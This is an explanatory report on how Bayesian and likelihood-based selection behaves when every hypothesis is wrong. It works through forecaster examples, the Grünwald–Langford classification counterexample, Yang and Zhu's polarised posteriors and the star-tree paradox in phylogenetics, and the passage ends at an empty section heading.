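# When likelihood-based selection favours coherent but miscalibrated predictors

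## What it means to select a predictor by likelihood

Bayesian inference is a method of revising beliefs as data come in. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible observation, and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight before any data arrive. Bayes' rule produces the new weights, called the posterior, by multiplying each prior weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to the observed data (the likelihood) and rescaling the results to sum to one.

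The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses under consideration. It rarely contains the process that generated the data, and when it doesn't, statisticians call it misspecified. Bayes' rule still favours whichever hypothesis gave the data the highest probability. With enough data, it can put nearly all the weight on a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent but don't match how often events happen. Neural networks are under a similar pressure, because developers train many of them, including language models, to maximise the probability of the training data. It is harder to say how far this parallel extends to the workings of a network, and an answer has to start from the Bayesian case.

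### A contest scored by log loss

The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, an event that happens after a forecast of 0.9 costs 0.105. After a forecast of 0.5 it costs 0.693, after 0.1 it costs 2.303, and after a forecast of zero the loss is infinite. Write L(h) for the total loss of hypothesis h over the data. Bayes' rule for two hypotheses g and h then becomes

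log posterior odds of g over h = log prior odds of g over h + L(h) − L(g).

The prior gives one predictor a head start over another, and after that their relative standing depends on the running difference in their scores. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi (2009) draws an analogy with natural selection: hypotheses are competing replicators, the posterior is the make-up of the population, and fitness is proportional to likelihood. Just as a variant can take over a population by being fitter than the other variants present, a hypothesis can come to dominate the posterior by predicting better than its rivals, even if it predicts poorly in absolute terms.

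There is a sound reason to score forecasters this way. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is smallest when the forecaster states the true probability. If an event has true probability q and the forecast is p, the forecaster pays, on average, an excess of

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

over someone who states q. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the forecast from the truth. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so a true hypothesis has the best expected score of all. If no hypothesis is true, the same score only ranks errors.

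### When every hypothesis is wrong

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that the influence of a bad prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not fix a misspecified hypothesis class. The data instead identify the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Statisticians call this the pseudo-true parameter, a term defined in *Weak convergence of Bayes estimators under general loss functions* (2025). This report uses "pseudo-true member" to cover hypotheses of any kind.

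Berk (1966) proved the founding result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. He showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set he called the asymptotic carrier, which consists of the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the conditions simply for a finite list of hypotheses and independent observations: every hypothesis has a finite KL divergence from the truth, one of them has the smallest, and the prior gives each some weight. The posterior behaves this way because, by the law of large numbers, the average gap in log loss between two hypotheses converges to the difference between their KL divergences, so the log odds grow in proportion to the number of observations and the odds grow exponentially.

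The conditions become more restrictive when the list of candidates is infinite. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved concentration for very large classes by restricting the size of the class and how the prior spreads its weight. Shalizi extended the result to data with complicated dependence over time, and gave an example of what the conditions must exclude. Suppose the class includes, for every finite record, the hypothesis that this record will repeat forever. At any moment one of these hypotheses has predicted the past perfectly, but it will usually fail soon afterwards, and another will then fit the longer record. If the prior gives such hypotheses too much weight, the posterior keeps shifting from one to the next indefinitely. Shalizi's theorems therefore require the prior to suit the process that generates the data,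 and he found no conditions on the prior alone that guarantee convergence under misspecification.

Likelihood may not single out one predictor even in the limit, because Berk's carrier can contain several hypotheses. He gave an example in which the posterior never settles among them. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) refines his theorem for classes with a continuum of parameters. Among parameters with equally small KL divergence, the posterior concentrates on those with the lowest local learning coefficient. This coefficient measures complexity and is lower for broad, robust solutions than for isolated ones that need many parameters to take exact values.

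### Two forecasters

A small example illustrates most of the phenomenon. A long series of yes-or-no cases is divided into two equal halves. The answer is yes in 75 per cent of cases in the first half and 25 per cent in the second. Forecaster A cannot tell the halves apart and always gives yes a probability of 0.5. Forecaster B can tell them apart but exaggerates the difference, giving yes a probability of 0.9 in the first half and 0.1 in the second.

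A is calibrated, meaning that a fraction q of the cases it gives probability q turn out true. It gives every case probability 0.5, and half of all cases are yes. B is badly miscalibrated, since outcomes it gives probability 0.9 happen only three times in four. Yet B has the lower expected log loss, at 0.655 per case compared with 0.693 for A. Starting from even odds, the expected log odds after 200 cases are 7.7 in favour of B, which corresponds to odds of about 2,200 to 1.

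The decomposition in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) explains this. It splits any forecaster's expected loss into loss from miscalibration, loss from information that the forecast discards, and uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true frequencies. The rounded values for A and B are as follows.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Information lost | Remaining uncertainty | Expected log loss |
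|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.131 | 0.562 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.092 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.655 |

B loses 0.092 by exaggerating, less than the 0.131 A loses by ignoring the difference between the halves. Selection by likelihood therefore favours B despite its miscalibration, because the information it gains outweighs the loss from exaggerating. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, had already proved a general decomposition of this kind for weather forecasts. He observed that one scheme's lack of reliability might be outweighed by another's lack of resolution, his term for the information a forecast carries.

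B can exaggerate only so much before it loses to A. If B said 0.95 and 0.05, its loss would rise to 0.787 and A would win easily; the break-even point is close to 0.92. That point depends on the scoring rule, as Bröcker suspected such rankings would. The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The original B also beats A under this score, by 0.21 to 0.25. But the B that says 0.95 now wins too, with 0.2275, so the Brier score allows more exaggeration before A wins.

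The figure of 2,200 to 1 is converted from an average of log odds, and single runs vary widely around that average. After 200 cases the average is 7.7 and the standard deviation is about 13, so A is still ahead in about 28 per cent of runs. After 2,000 cases, A is ahead in about 3 per cent. Berk's theorem describes what happens as the number of cases grows without limit, and a modest sample can still strongly favour either predictor.

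### Coherent is not the same as calibrated

Calibration concerns the fit between forecasts and events, while coherence is internal to the forecaster. A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the rules of probability and they update by Bayes' rule, so that no set of bets they regard as fair guarantees them a loss. This is a weak requirement. In a comment printed with Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagined somebody who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is perfectly coherent, though Kadane did not expect the forecasts to stay correct for many days.

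Dawid's 1982 paper proves that a coherent forecaster must expect to be well calibrated. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of rain each day for the next day, then learns whether it rained. Suppose also that we select a set of days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand, such as taking all days with a forecast near 0.3. The forecaster must believe, with probability one, that if the set is infinite, the difference between the share of rainy days and the average forecast will tend to zero. The proof uses the fact that, under the forecaster's own probabilities, each forecast error has an expected value of zero given the past, so the average error over the set tends to zero.

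A coherent forecaster is certain in advance of being calibrated, however the weather behaves. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that this depends on feedback, since a coherent assessor who doesn't know earlier outcomes need not expect calibration. Dawid found the consequences with feedback destructive. If 80 per cent of temperatures have been above the forecaster's stated medians, coherence still requires the forecaster to treat the next one as equally likely to fall above or below its median. Correcting the forecasts in light of the record would be sensible, but it is incoherent unless the original distribution already provided for it. The theorem also conflicts with Cromwell's rule, that nothing which could really happen should get probability zero, because it assigns probability zero to miscalibration, which does happen.

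Kadane accepted the theorem but disputed this reading of it. He replied that no finite record contradicts a belief about an infinite limit, and that a fully specified distribution would already determine how to respond to every possible record. The logic is fair, though he conceded that no human could specify such a distribution. Dawid had wondered whether some coherent distribution might be immune to miscalibration, and Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is. Belot (2013) later strengthened the complaint in *Bayesian Orgulity*. On some problems, such as judging whether a number is rational from digits revealed one at a time, open-minded Bayesians typically fail to converge to the truth, yet each must be certain of success, which Belot calls a rationally mandatory arrogance.

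The two forecasters are a small example of this. A case is a hit when the outcome that B considered more likely occurs. In 200 cases there will be about 150 hits. The expected number is 180 under B's probabilities, with a standard deviation of 4.2, and 100 under A's, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so the record is about seven standard deviations from what either forecaster predicts. (A passes the simple calibration check but fails Dawid's stricter one on the cases where B's probability is 0.9.) A significance test would reject both forecasters. The posterior cannot reject both, because its weights on A and B must sum to one, so it concentrates further on one of them even though the record is nearly impossible under either.

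### The guarantee that survives, and what it leaves out

Something does hold without any assumption about the truth. A Bayesian who has to issue a single forecast uses the predictive mixture, the average of the hypotheses' forecasts with the posterior weights. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence of data is the sum, over all hypotheses, of the prior weight times the probability the hypothesis gave. That sum is at least as large as any single term in it. Take minus the logarithm, as *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) does, and the result is

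total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of h + log(1/prior weight of h)

for every hypothesis h and every possible sequence. With even prior weights on A and B the mixture can never fall more than 0.693 behind the better of the two, in total, over any number of cases. A hypothesis that started at one in a million costs at most 13.8.

This guarantee is strong, but its benchmark is modest because it compares the mixture only with B, not with a fixed blend of A and B. With equal starting weights, the mixture forecasts 0.7 and 0.3. Its expected loss is 0.568, almost as low as the 0.562 of a forecaster who knows the true frequencies. A weight of 0.625 on B would match those frequencies exactly, at 0.75 and 0.25, but updating keeps moving the weight towards one and the 0.7 forecast towards 0.9. The data therefore turn a nearly calibrated forecaster into a miscalibrated one, raising its expected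 loss by about 0.086 per case, while the guarantee continues to hold.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss misspecification as a problem for any reasoner that is smaller than the world it reasons about and so cannot hold a true hypothesis of the whole world. The web version from their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats hypotheses as experts whom the reasoner trusts to varying degrees. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* uses this comparison to derive the bounded-loss guarantee, then lists what can go wrong for anyone who wants more than bounded loss: the posterior may oscillate forever, probabilities may be miscalibrated, the mean and other statistics may be wrong by any amount, estimates of latent (unobserved) variables may be poor, and the reasoner may fail to identify causal structure.

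Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* shows that tosses of a fair coin are enough to make a posterior oscillate. It considers two hypotheses, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. If the biases are two to one, each head doubles the odds in favour of the heads hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the log odds follow a random walk. The walk returns to its starting point infinitely often and moves far away in between. After 10,000 tosses, one of the two hypotheses will hold more than 99 per cent of the posterior in roughly 94 runs out of 100, although both are equally far from the truth.

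A predictor selected by likelihood can have the wrong mean because log loss depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. For a quantity that is always zero, suppose one hypothesis assigns probability 0.999 to zero and 0.001 to one billion, while another assigns 0.99 to zero and 0.01 to one. The first has the lower loss and is selected, even though its mean is one million.

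Selection by likelihood can get a latent variable wrong when the hypothesis that misdescribes it makes better predictions. Suppose a coin is a quarter that lands heads 75 per cent of the time, and the class contains only a nickel that lands heads 70 per cent of the time and a quarter that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The posterior will become certain that the coin is a nickel. The same can happen with causal structure, since a hypothesis that is wrong about what causes what can also make better predictions.

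The complaint that Bayes "selected the wrong model" can therefore mean three different things. It may mean that the posterior settled on a member that is not the best one available. Berk's theorem rules this out where its conditions hold, though in some classification problems it provably happens even with unlimited data. It may mean that the posterior became certain without grounds, as with the fair coin, where the pseudo-true member is not unique and near-certainty in either hypothesis is due only to chance in the tosses. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* counts this as an unattractive feature of the Bayesian approach to scientific inference. Or it may mean that the posterior settled on the best member but that member is miscalibrated, as with forecaster B. In the long run, neither more data nor a different prior over A and B will help, unless the prior excludes B outright.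 The remedy has to come from outside the comparison of A and B, for example by adding to the class a corrected B that assigns 0.75 where the original assigns 0.9.

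## A proof that Bayesian classification can stay wrong with unlimited data

Berk's theorem guarantees that the posterior settles on the pseudo-true member of a finite list, but the guarantee does not extend to infinite lists. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, proved that the posterior can keep favouring worse hypotheses over the best one however much data arrives, even if the best one has half the prior weight. Their example concerns classification, which means predicting a yes-or-no label from an input, so the failure produces wrong labels as well as wrong probabilities.

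The theorem covers several related learners. The full Bayesian classifier predicts whichever label is more probable under the predictive mixture. The MAP (maximum a posteriori) classifier uses the single hypothesis with the largest posterior weight. Minimum description length (MDL) learning picks the classifier that minimises the total number of bits needed to specify the classifier and encode the labels with it. MDL and MAP are nearly equivalent here because an efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome with probability p, so a short description corresponds to a high posterior weight.

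### From classifiers to probabilities

A classifier outputs a label with no probability attached, and Bayes' rule needs probabilities. Grünwald and Langford use a common conversion. They pair each classifier with an error rate θ, and the pair gives probability 1 − θ to the label that the classifier outputs and θ to the other label, whatever the input. Every classifier has its own θ, with a prior over its possible values. If a classifier gets a fraction e of m examples wrong, the best-fitting θ is e, and the total log loss in bits is m × H(e), where

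H(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e)).

This function, the binary entropy, rises from 0 at e = 0 to 1 at e = 0.5, so in that range fewer errors always mean a higher likelihood.

The conversion looks harmless. If the best classifier beats guessing, the pseudo-true member of the resulting class is that classifier paired with its true error rate, so a posterior that concentrated on this member would identify both correctly. When Grünwald and Langford presented the problem to three self-described Bayesians, all three proposed this conversion.

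The failure comes from assuming that a classifier errs equally often on every input, which is rarely true. This misspecification is subtle. In the main example, the good classifier's stated probabilities are exactly right for anyone who sees only its outputs. They are wrong only because other parts of the input carry further information about the label. Grünwald and Langford also describe a variant in which the good classifier is the best possible rule given the whole input, and the constant error rate is the only false assumption. The proof for MAP and MDL applies to this variant unchanged.

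### One good classifier and infinitely many bad ones

Each input is an infinite string of bits, one for each classifier, and each classifier outputs its own bit. A fair coin decides the true label. A biased coin then makes the example hard with probability 2μ′ and easy otherwise. On easy examples, all the bad classifiers are right. On hard examples, each has a 50 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, so its overall error rate is μ′. The good classifier has a lower error rate, μ, which is the same on easy and hard examples.

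The prior can give the good classifier any weight below 1, but the weights of the bad ones must fall off slowly enough that naming the k-th classifier takes little more than log₂ k bits. One way is to put the classifiers into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, make each group's weight roughly proportional to the inverse square of the group's number, and divide that weight equally among its members. Priors that fall off this slowly are called heavy-tailed. Rissanen's universal prior for the integers, a standard choice in MDL, is one of them. If the weights fall like 1/k² instead, the same argument works only when the good classifier's error rate is below about 0.16, and the damage is smaller.

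Grünwald and Langford draw the good classifier at random from the prior, so the prior is objectively correct about which classifier is best. The failure occurs whichever classifier they draw, so a bad guess in the prior about which classifier is good cannot explain it.

For MAP and MDL, the theorem applies to any μ between 0 and 0.5 and any μ′ with μ ≤ μ′ < H(μ)/2. For each such pair, there is a learning problem in which the best classifier has error rate μ, but for all large m the learner chooses one with error rate μ′ with probability at least 1 − 3exp(−2√m).

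### Why a bad classifier wins

Suppose μ = 0.2 and μ′ = 0.35, so that 70 per cent of examples are hard, and there are m = 100 examples. The chance that a particular bad classifier guesses all 70 or so hard examples correctly is about 2⁻⁷⁰. But there are infinitely many bad classifiers, and one of roughly the first 2⁷⁰ will probably guess them all correctly. Since it is also right on the easy examples, it fits the whole sample perfectly. Grünwald and Langford prove that, with probability approaching 1, slightly more than 2^(2μ′m) bad classifiers will include one that fits perfectly in this way.

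The rest of the proof shows that this lucky bad classifier has enough prior weight to end up with the higher posterior probability. Under a heavy-tailed prior, naming it takes about 70 bits, and encoding the labels with it then takes almost none. The good classifier takes few bits to name, but it makes about 20 errors, so encoding the labels with it takes 100 × H(0.2), or about 72 bits. Each bit is worth a factor of two in the posterior odds, so the difference of a little over two bits favours the bad classifier by between four and five to one. In general, naming the bad classifier and encoding the labels with it takes about 2μ′ bits per example, compared with H(μ) for the good one, so the theorem requires μ′ < H(μ)/2.

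This calculation keeps only the terms that grow in proportion to the number of examples. At 100 examples, the omitted terms can outweigh the two-bit margin. The grouped prior described above adds about 12 bits to the bad classifier's name, and chance variation in the numbers of hard examples and errors typically shifts the comparison by about 9 bits. These terms shrink toward zero per example as the sample grows. At 100,000 examples, the margin is about 2,200 bits, while chance variation is about 300 bits.

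The winner is also severely miscalibrated. With a uniform prior on θ, a perfect record over 100 examples gives an estimated error rate of about 1 per cent, when the true rate is 35 per cent. Its expected log loss on a new example is about 2.3 bits, compared with 0.72 for the good classifier. More data make this worse, because a longer perfect record moves the estimated error rate closer to zero while the true rate stays at 35 per cent. *Safe learning* (Grünwald, 2010) states that the KL divergence between the truth and the distribution that MDL selects tends to infinity.

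Any one bad classifier eventually fails, because each new example has a 35 per cent chance of spoiling its record. When that happens, another bad classifier from further down the list soon takes over. As van Ommen (2015) puts it in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, the particular bad model "keeps changing". The same thing happens in Shalizi's example of endlessly repeating records.

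### How large the damage can be

The gap between H(μ)/2 and μ is widest at μ = 0.2, where the learner's error rate can come arbitrarily close to 0.361, about 0.16 above that of the best classifier. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, later showed that the exact worst case for MDL is 1 − 2^(−H(μ)), or about 0.39 at μ = 0.2. Their construction is simpler because it does not divide examples into easy and hard. Every bad classifier errs independently with probability μ′ on each example, so finding one with no training errors takes log₂(1/(1 − μ′)) bits per example. For μ′ = 0.35, this is 62 bits per 100 examples instead of 70, so MDL can select classifiers with even higher error rates.

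The full Bayesian classifier is harder to analyse because it averages over many hypotheses, so Grünwald and Langford change the example. All classifiers, including the good one, now guess on hard examples. On easy examples the good classifier is always right, while the bad ones occasionally all make the same mistake, and the predictive mixture makes it too. Grünwald and Langford can prove only a smaller excess error this way, about 0.059 at μ = 0.2, but they strongly suspect that the true figure matches the 0.16 for MAP and MDL. In their 2004 conference version, they stated the larger figure for the full Bayesian classifier too, but only sketched the proof. In the 2007 paper, they thank Marcus Hutter for finding an error in an earlier version of the theorem.

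They also prove an upper limit on the share of mistakes. Whenever the Bayesian classifier makes a mistake, the predictive mixture has given the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that example is at least one bit. The mixture's total loss is at most a slowly growing amount above the good classifier's, which is about H(μ) bits per example. The share of mistakes over the whole sequence therefore cannot end up above H(μ).

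This limit is weak, since at μ = 0.2 it allows an error rate of 0.72, which is worse than tossing a coin. According to Grünwald, the full Bayesian classifier can do substantially worse than random guessing however much data it has, whereas MDL never does once the sample is large. The exact worst-case error for MDL is consistent with this, since it is always below one half.

### Which conditions for consistency fail

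This failure does not contradict the theorems on Bayesian consistency. A classic theorem by Doob guarantees that the posterior concentrates on the truth if the hypothesis class is countable and contains it. The failure therefore depends on misspecification, but the misspecification can be slight. For any ε > 0, Grünwald and Langford can build an example in which the pseudo-true member's KL divergence from the truth is ε and the posterior still fails to concentrate on that member.

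Theorems that do allow for misspecification typically assume that the class is either simple or convex. A class is simple if, for example, it is finite or has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way). It is convex if every mixture of its members is also a member. Grünwald and Langford's class has infinite VC dimension and is not convex.

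The conditions of Kleijn and van der Vaart locate the failure more exactly. They require the prior to put some weight near the pseudo-true member, which it does here. They also require that finitely many convex sets cover all the members at any given distance from the pseudo-true member, and that everything in those sets, including mixtures, predict measurably worse than the pseudo-true member.

The example violates this second requirement. If finitely many sets cover infinitely many bad classifiers, one set must contain infinitely many of them, along with their mixtures. One such mixture gives equal weight to a great many bad classifiers, all with stated error rates close to zero. On easy examples they are all right, so the mixture's log loss is almost zero. On hard examples they split evenly, so its log loss is one bit. With μ′ = 0.35, the mixture's expected log loss is about 0.70 bits,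 compared with 0.72 for the good classifier, which is the pseudo-true member. The mixture has the lower expected loss exactly when μ′ is below H(μ)/2, the condition in the theorem.

Someone who cares only about log loss may therefore see little wrong with the predictive mixture. But it is a poor way to choose labels, because on hard examples an even mixture of bad classifiers does no better than chance, while the good classifier is right 80 per cent of the time.

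Other consistency theorems for misspecified models do not rule out this failure. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, name the results of Kleijn and van der Vaart, De Blasi and Walker (2013) and Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2015) as the strongest they know of. All three require substantially stronger conditions than consistency does when the model class contains the truth.

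One obvious repair, adding all the mixtures to make the class convex, can make classification worse. Grünwald and Langford show why with three classifiers. On each example, one classifier chosen at random is right, and the other two share the result of a single coin toss, so each has an error rate of one third. The mixture with the lowest log loss weights them equally and treats each as infallible. Its loss is 0.79 bits, compared with 0.92 for any one of them. All three are right half the time. Otherwise two are wrong and outvote the third, so the mixture's error rate is one half. Its calibration is even worse, since any label it gives probability 2/3 is always wrong. This mixture is the pseudo-true member of the enlarged class, but a posterior that converged to it would classify worse than before.

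Another way to remove the inconsistency is to enlarge the model class until it contains the true distribution, by putting a prior on all possible classifiers and all the ways their error rates might depend on the input. Some Bayesian and MDL methods for decision trees partly do this by estimating a separate error rate for each leaf. However, learning with the fully enlarged class may take far more data.

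### A method that does converge

A different learning rule finds the good classifier from the same prior and the same data. It relies on a result that Blumer and colleagues published in 1987, the Occam's razor bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier c in the list satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m],

where P(c) is its prior weight. The rule sets δ to 1/m and picks the classifier for which the right-hand side is smallest. Grünwald and Langford prove that its error rate converges to the best in the class for every learning problem and every prior that gives each classifier some weight.

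The table shows both rules applied to the worked example with 100 examples, assuming the good classifier has prior weight one half. The bit counts again omit lower-order terms.

| | Good classifier | Lucky bad classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.20 | 0 |
| True error | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Bits to name it | 1 | 70 |
| Bits to encode the labels | 72 | 0 |
| Total description length | 73 | 70 |
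| Occam's razor bound | 0.36 | 0.52 |

MDL selects the bad classifier because it gives equal weight to the bits needed to name a classifier and the bits needed to encode the labels using it. The label bits measure log loss, which is a poor measure of the number of errors. An error rate of 0.2 already requires 72 per cent as many label bits as pure guessing. The Occam's razor bound counts errors directly and penalises long names more heavily. As the sample grows, the bound for the good classifier falls towards 0.20, while the bound for a bad classifier that makes no errors on the sample stays near 0.49.

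Zhu and Srebro reach a similar conclusion by multiplying the length of the name in MDL by a constant. Any fixed multiple leaves some excess error in the worst case. For that error to converge to zero, the multiple must grow with the sample size m, ideally roughly in proportion to √m.

### An artificial example and its reach

Several people told Grünwald and Langford that their learning problem was unnatural. The two agreed that it is unlikely to arise in practice, but replied that related phenomena might occur in more practical settings. They called for research into which kinds of misspecification Bayesian inference can tolerate, and did not mean to show that it is bad. Grünwald and van Ommen later found similar behaviour in simulations of ordinary linear regression, and describe the classification example as "much more artificial".

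The counterexample is artificial, but it refutes the claim that Bayesian updating always finds the best member of its class given enough data, even when the prior gives that member generous weight. Any such guarantee has to include conditions on the class. The counterexample does not show how often the failure occurs. Zhu and Srebro treat their worst-case figures as a baseline that particular priors may improve on. They cite earlier work by Manoj and Srebro on a prior that favours short computer programs. With that prior, always choosing the simplest classifier that fits the data perfectly raises the error rate by only a limited amount, although in the worst case over all priors the same rule can push it towards 1.

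The example also needs an enormous number of candidates. With a finite list of n classifiers, the argument applies only while the number of examples is below about log₂ n, after which lucky classifiers become scarce. The learner must also be able to find the lucky classifier among some 2⁷⁰ others. Bayes' rule does so because it weighs every hypothesis by definition, but a training procedure that examines far fewer candidates might never come across it. Grünwald and Langford left open whether their result extends to classifiers with real-valued outputs, such as neural networks. They thought similar cases were likely to exist, since the corresponding probability models are usually misspecified too, but they had no proof.

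## Near-certainty about one of several wrong models

Grünwald and Langford's example needs infinitely many bad classifiers, but Demski's coin example showed that two candidate models are enough for a posterior to put nearly all its probability on a wrong model. The two models only have to be about equally wrong and make different predictions. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, worked out when this happens. They studied the problem because biologists who use Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees kept getting posterior probabilities close to 100 per cent, sometimes for trees that contradicted each other.

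### A fair coin and two biased models

Suppose a coin is fair, and the two models under comparison give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. Both have the same KL divergence from the truth. The log odds follow a random walk, as in Demski's example, but each toss now changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. Starting from even odds,

log odds of 0.6 over 0.4 = 0.405 × (heads − tails).

The posterior lies between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the log odds are within 4.6 of zero, so the numbers of heads and tails can differ by no more than 11. In an even number of tosses the difference is also even, so just 11 outcomes qualify, from ten extra tails to ten extra heads, however long the series is. The typical difference, however, grows in proportion to √n, and each qualifying outcome has a probability of about 0.8/√n. The exact chance of a posterior in this range is 0.272 at 1,000 tosses, 0.0876 at 10,000,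 0.0277 at 100,000 and 0.0088 at a million.

Getting 500,500 heads in a million tosses is ordinary for a fair coin. However, if the only models considered put the probability of heads at 0.4 or 0.6, this result gives odds of about 10¹⁷⁶ to 1 in favour of 0.6.

Exact ties are rare in practice, so Yang and Zhu also compared 0.6 with a slightly better model, 0.42. Each head raises the log odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.357, and each tail lowers them by 0.372. The log odds fall by an average of 0.0074 per toss, with a standard deviation of 0.364. After 1,000 tosses, their mean is −7.4 and their standard deviation is 11.5. The worse model gets more than 99 per cent of the posterior if the log odds exceed 4.6, which is 1.05 standard deviations above the mean and happens in 14.8 per cent of datasets. The better model gets more than 99 per cent in about 59 per cent of datasets. So in about one fifth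 of the datasets where one model gets more than 99 per cent of the posterior, that model is the worse one.

Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The better model eventually wins, as Berk's theorem implies, but its average lead does not exceed one standard deviation until about 2,400 tosses. From 36 to 11,611 tosses, the worse model has more than a 1 per cent chance of receiving over 99 per cent of the posterior probability.

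The problem disappears if both models err in the same direction. If they predict 0.4 and 0.42, the average gap in log loss is still 0.0074 per toss, since 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from the truth. But the two models give each toss nearly the same probability, so the standard deviation of the gap per toss drops from 0.364 to 0.041. After 1,000 tosses the better model leads by 7.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3, so it almost never loses.

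### Whether the models coincide at their best fit

Most models have free parameters, so Yang and Zhu compare the best-fitting version of each, called its pseudo-true member. They call two models distinct if these versions make different predictions. When models are equally wrong, what happens in large samples depends on whether they are distinct.

If the models are distinct, each observation is more probable under one than the other. These gaps average zero, but their running total still tends to move away from zero, as with the coin. Each model's posterior probability ends up near 0 in half of all large datasets and near 1 in the other half, which is the "ugly" behaviour of the title.

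If the best-fitting versions coincide, no such gaps accumulate. The log odds then depend on how the estimated parameters scatter around their best values, and this contribution stays about the same size as more data are added. In Yang and Zhu's example, a balance has no bias, but one model assumes an unknown negative bias and the other an unknown positive bias. Both fit best with a bias of zero. If the models assume the right amount of measurement noise, either model's posterior probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many weighings there are. If they assume too little noise, values near 0 and 1 become more common. Yang and Zhu call this behaviour "bad".

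The posterior settles on a moderate value, the "good" case, only when the models are identical or overlap around the best fit. For example, if a coin is fair, a model that allows any probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.6 ends up with 5/6 of the posterior when compared with a model that allows any probability from 0 to 1. Yang and Zhu consider such comparisons unusual in science.

Two models that both contain the true distribution have the same best fit, so polarisation requires misspecification. It can still occur when the models have free parameters. Yang and Zhu drew data from a normal distribution with variance 1 and compared two normal models with a free mean, one with its variance fixed at 4 and the other at about 0.39. The two models are distinct but equally wrong, and the posterior polarises as it does for the coin.

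### The star-tree paradox

In evolutionary biology, the competing models are trees that describe the order in which species split from their common ancestors. The data are aligned DNA or protein sequences, and each position in the alignment (a site) counts as one observation. To compute a likelihood, biologists combine a tree with a model of how sequences change. The model of sequence change is always a simplification, so every combination is misspecified, even the one with the true tree.

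The first Bayesian analysis of this kind, in 1996, gave a reasonable tree for five species of great apes a posterior probability of 0.9999 from 739 sites. Near-certainty has since become so common that biologists often report the probability of a group of species only when it is below 100 per cent. Yet the favoured tree can change with the choice of species, the model of sequence change, or whether the analysis uses protein sequences or the DNA that encodes them.

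In earlier simulations, biologists generated sequences on a star tree, in which all the species split at once, and then allowed only trees with successive two-way splits. Three such trees were possible, and the data contained no information favouring any of them. Most biologists wanted each tree's posterior probability to approach one third. Instead, the probabilities varied between datasets and sometimes strongly favoured one tree.

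Those earlier studies used the correct model of sequence change. Under that model, each of the three trees fits best when its internal branch, the time between the two splits, shrinks to zero. All three then become the same star tree, and the posterior merely fluctuates. Yang and Zhu showed that a wrong model can make things worse. They generated sequences for four species with rates of change that varied between sites, and analysed them as if the rate were constant. The best-fitting internal branch was about 0.01 changes per site instead of zero, so the three trees remained distinct, and the posterior polarised.

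In a second set of simulations, one of the three trees was true, but its internal branch was very short (0.002 changes per site). The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated datasets in which the posterior assigned more than 99 per cent probability to a conclusion that did not warrant it.

| Sites | Star tree: any one tree above 99% | Short branch: a false tree above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9% | 3.8% |
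| 10,000 | 45.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 77.3% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 91.9% | 0% |
| 10,000,000 | 97.0% | 0% |

The right-hand column follows the pattern of the unequal coin. More data first make the error more common, and only later remove it.

Yang and Zhu argue that this mechanism may be a major cause of the implausible posteriors in real studies. A rival explanation is that sites do not evolve independently, so analysts overcount the evidence. This would make the problem worse in protein-coding genes, where sites interact more, than in non-coding DNA. Yang and Zhu say the evidence points the other way. Their argument is reasonable but indirect. The simulations show that misspecification can produce such posteriors, but they can't show how much of the overconfidence in published trees it accounts for.

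One can also argue that the posterior is correct given the models considered, and that the user erred by leaving out the true one. On that view, the remedy is to enlarge the hypothesis class. Adding the star tree does resolve the paradox, just as adding a fair coin would resolve the coin example, but biologists may not find simultaneous splits plausible, and the result becomes very sensitive to the prior. *Generalizing Bayesian phylogenetics to infer shared evolutionary events* describes a method that allows simultaneous and multi-way splits. In two genera of Philippine lizards, the method gave the conventional trees, which have only independent two-way splits, a combined posterior below 0.00003. That is strong evidence against the conventional trees if one trusts the larger class, but the larger class also relies on a simplified model of sequence change, so its near-certainty is open to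 the same doubts.

### Economics and brain imaging

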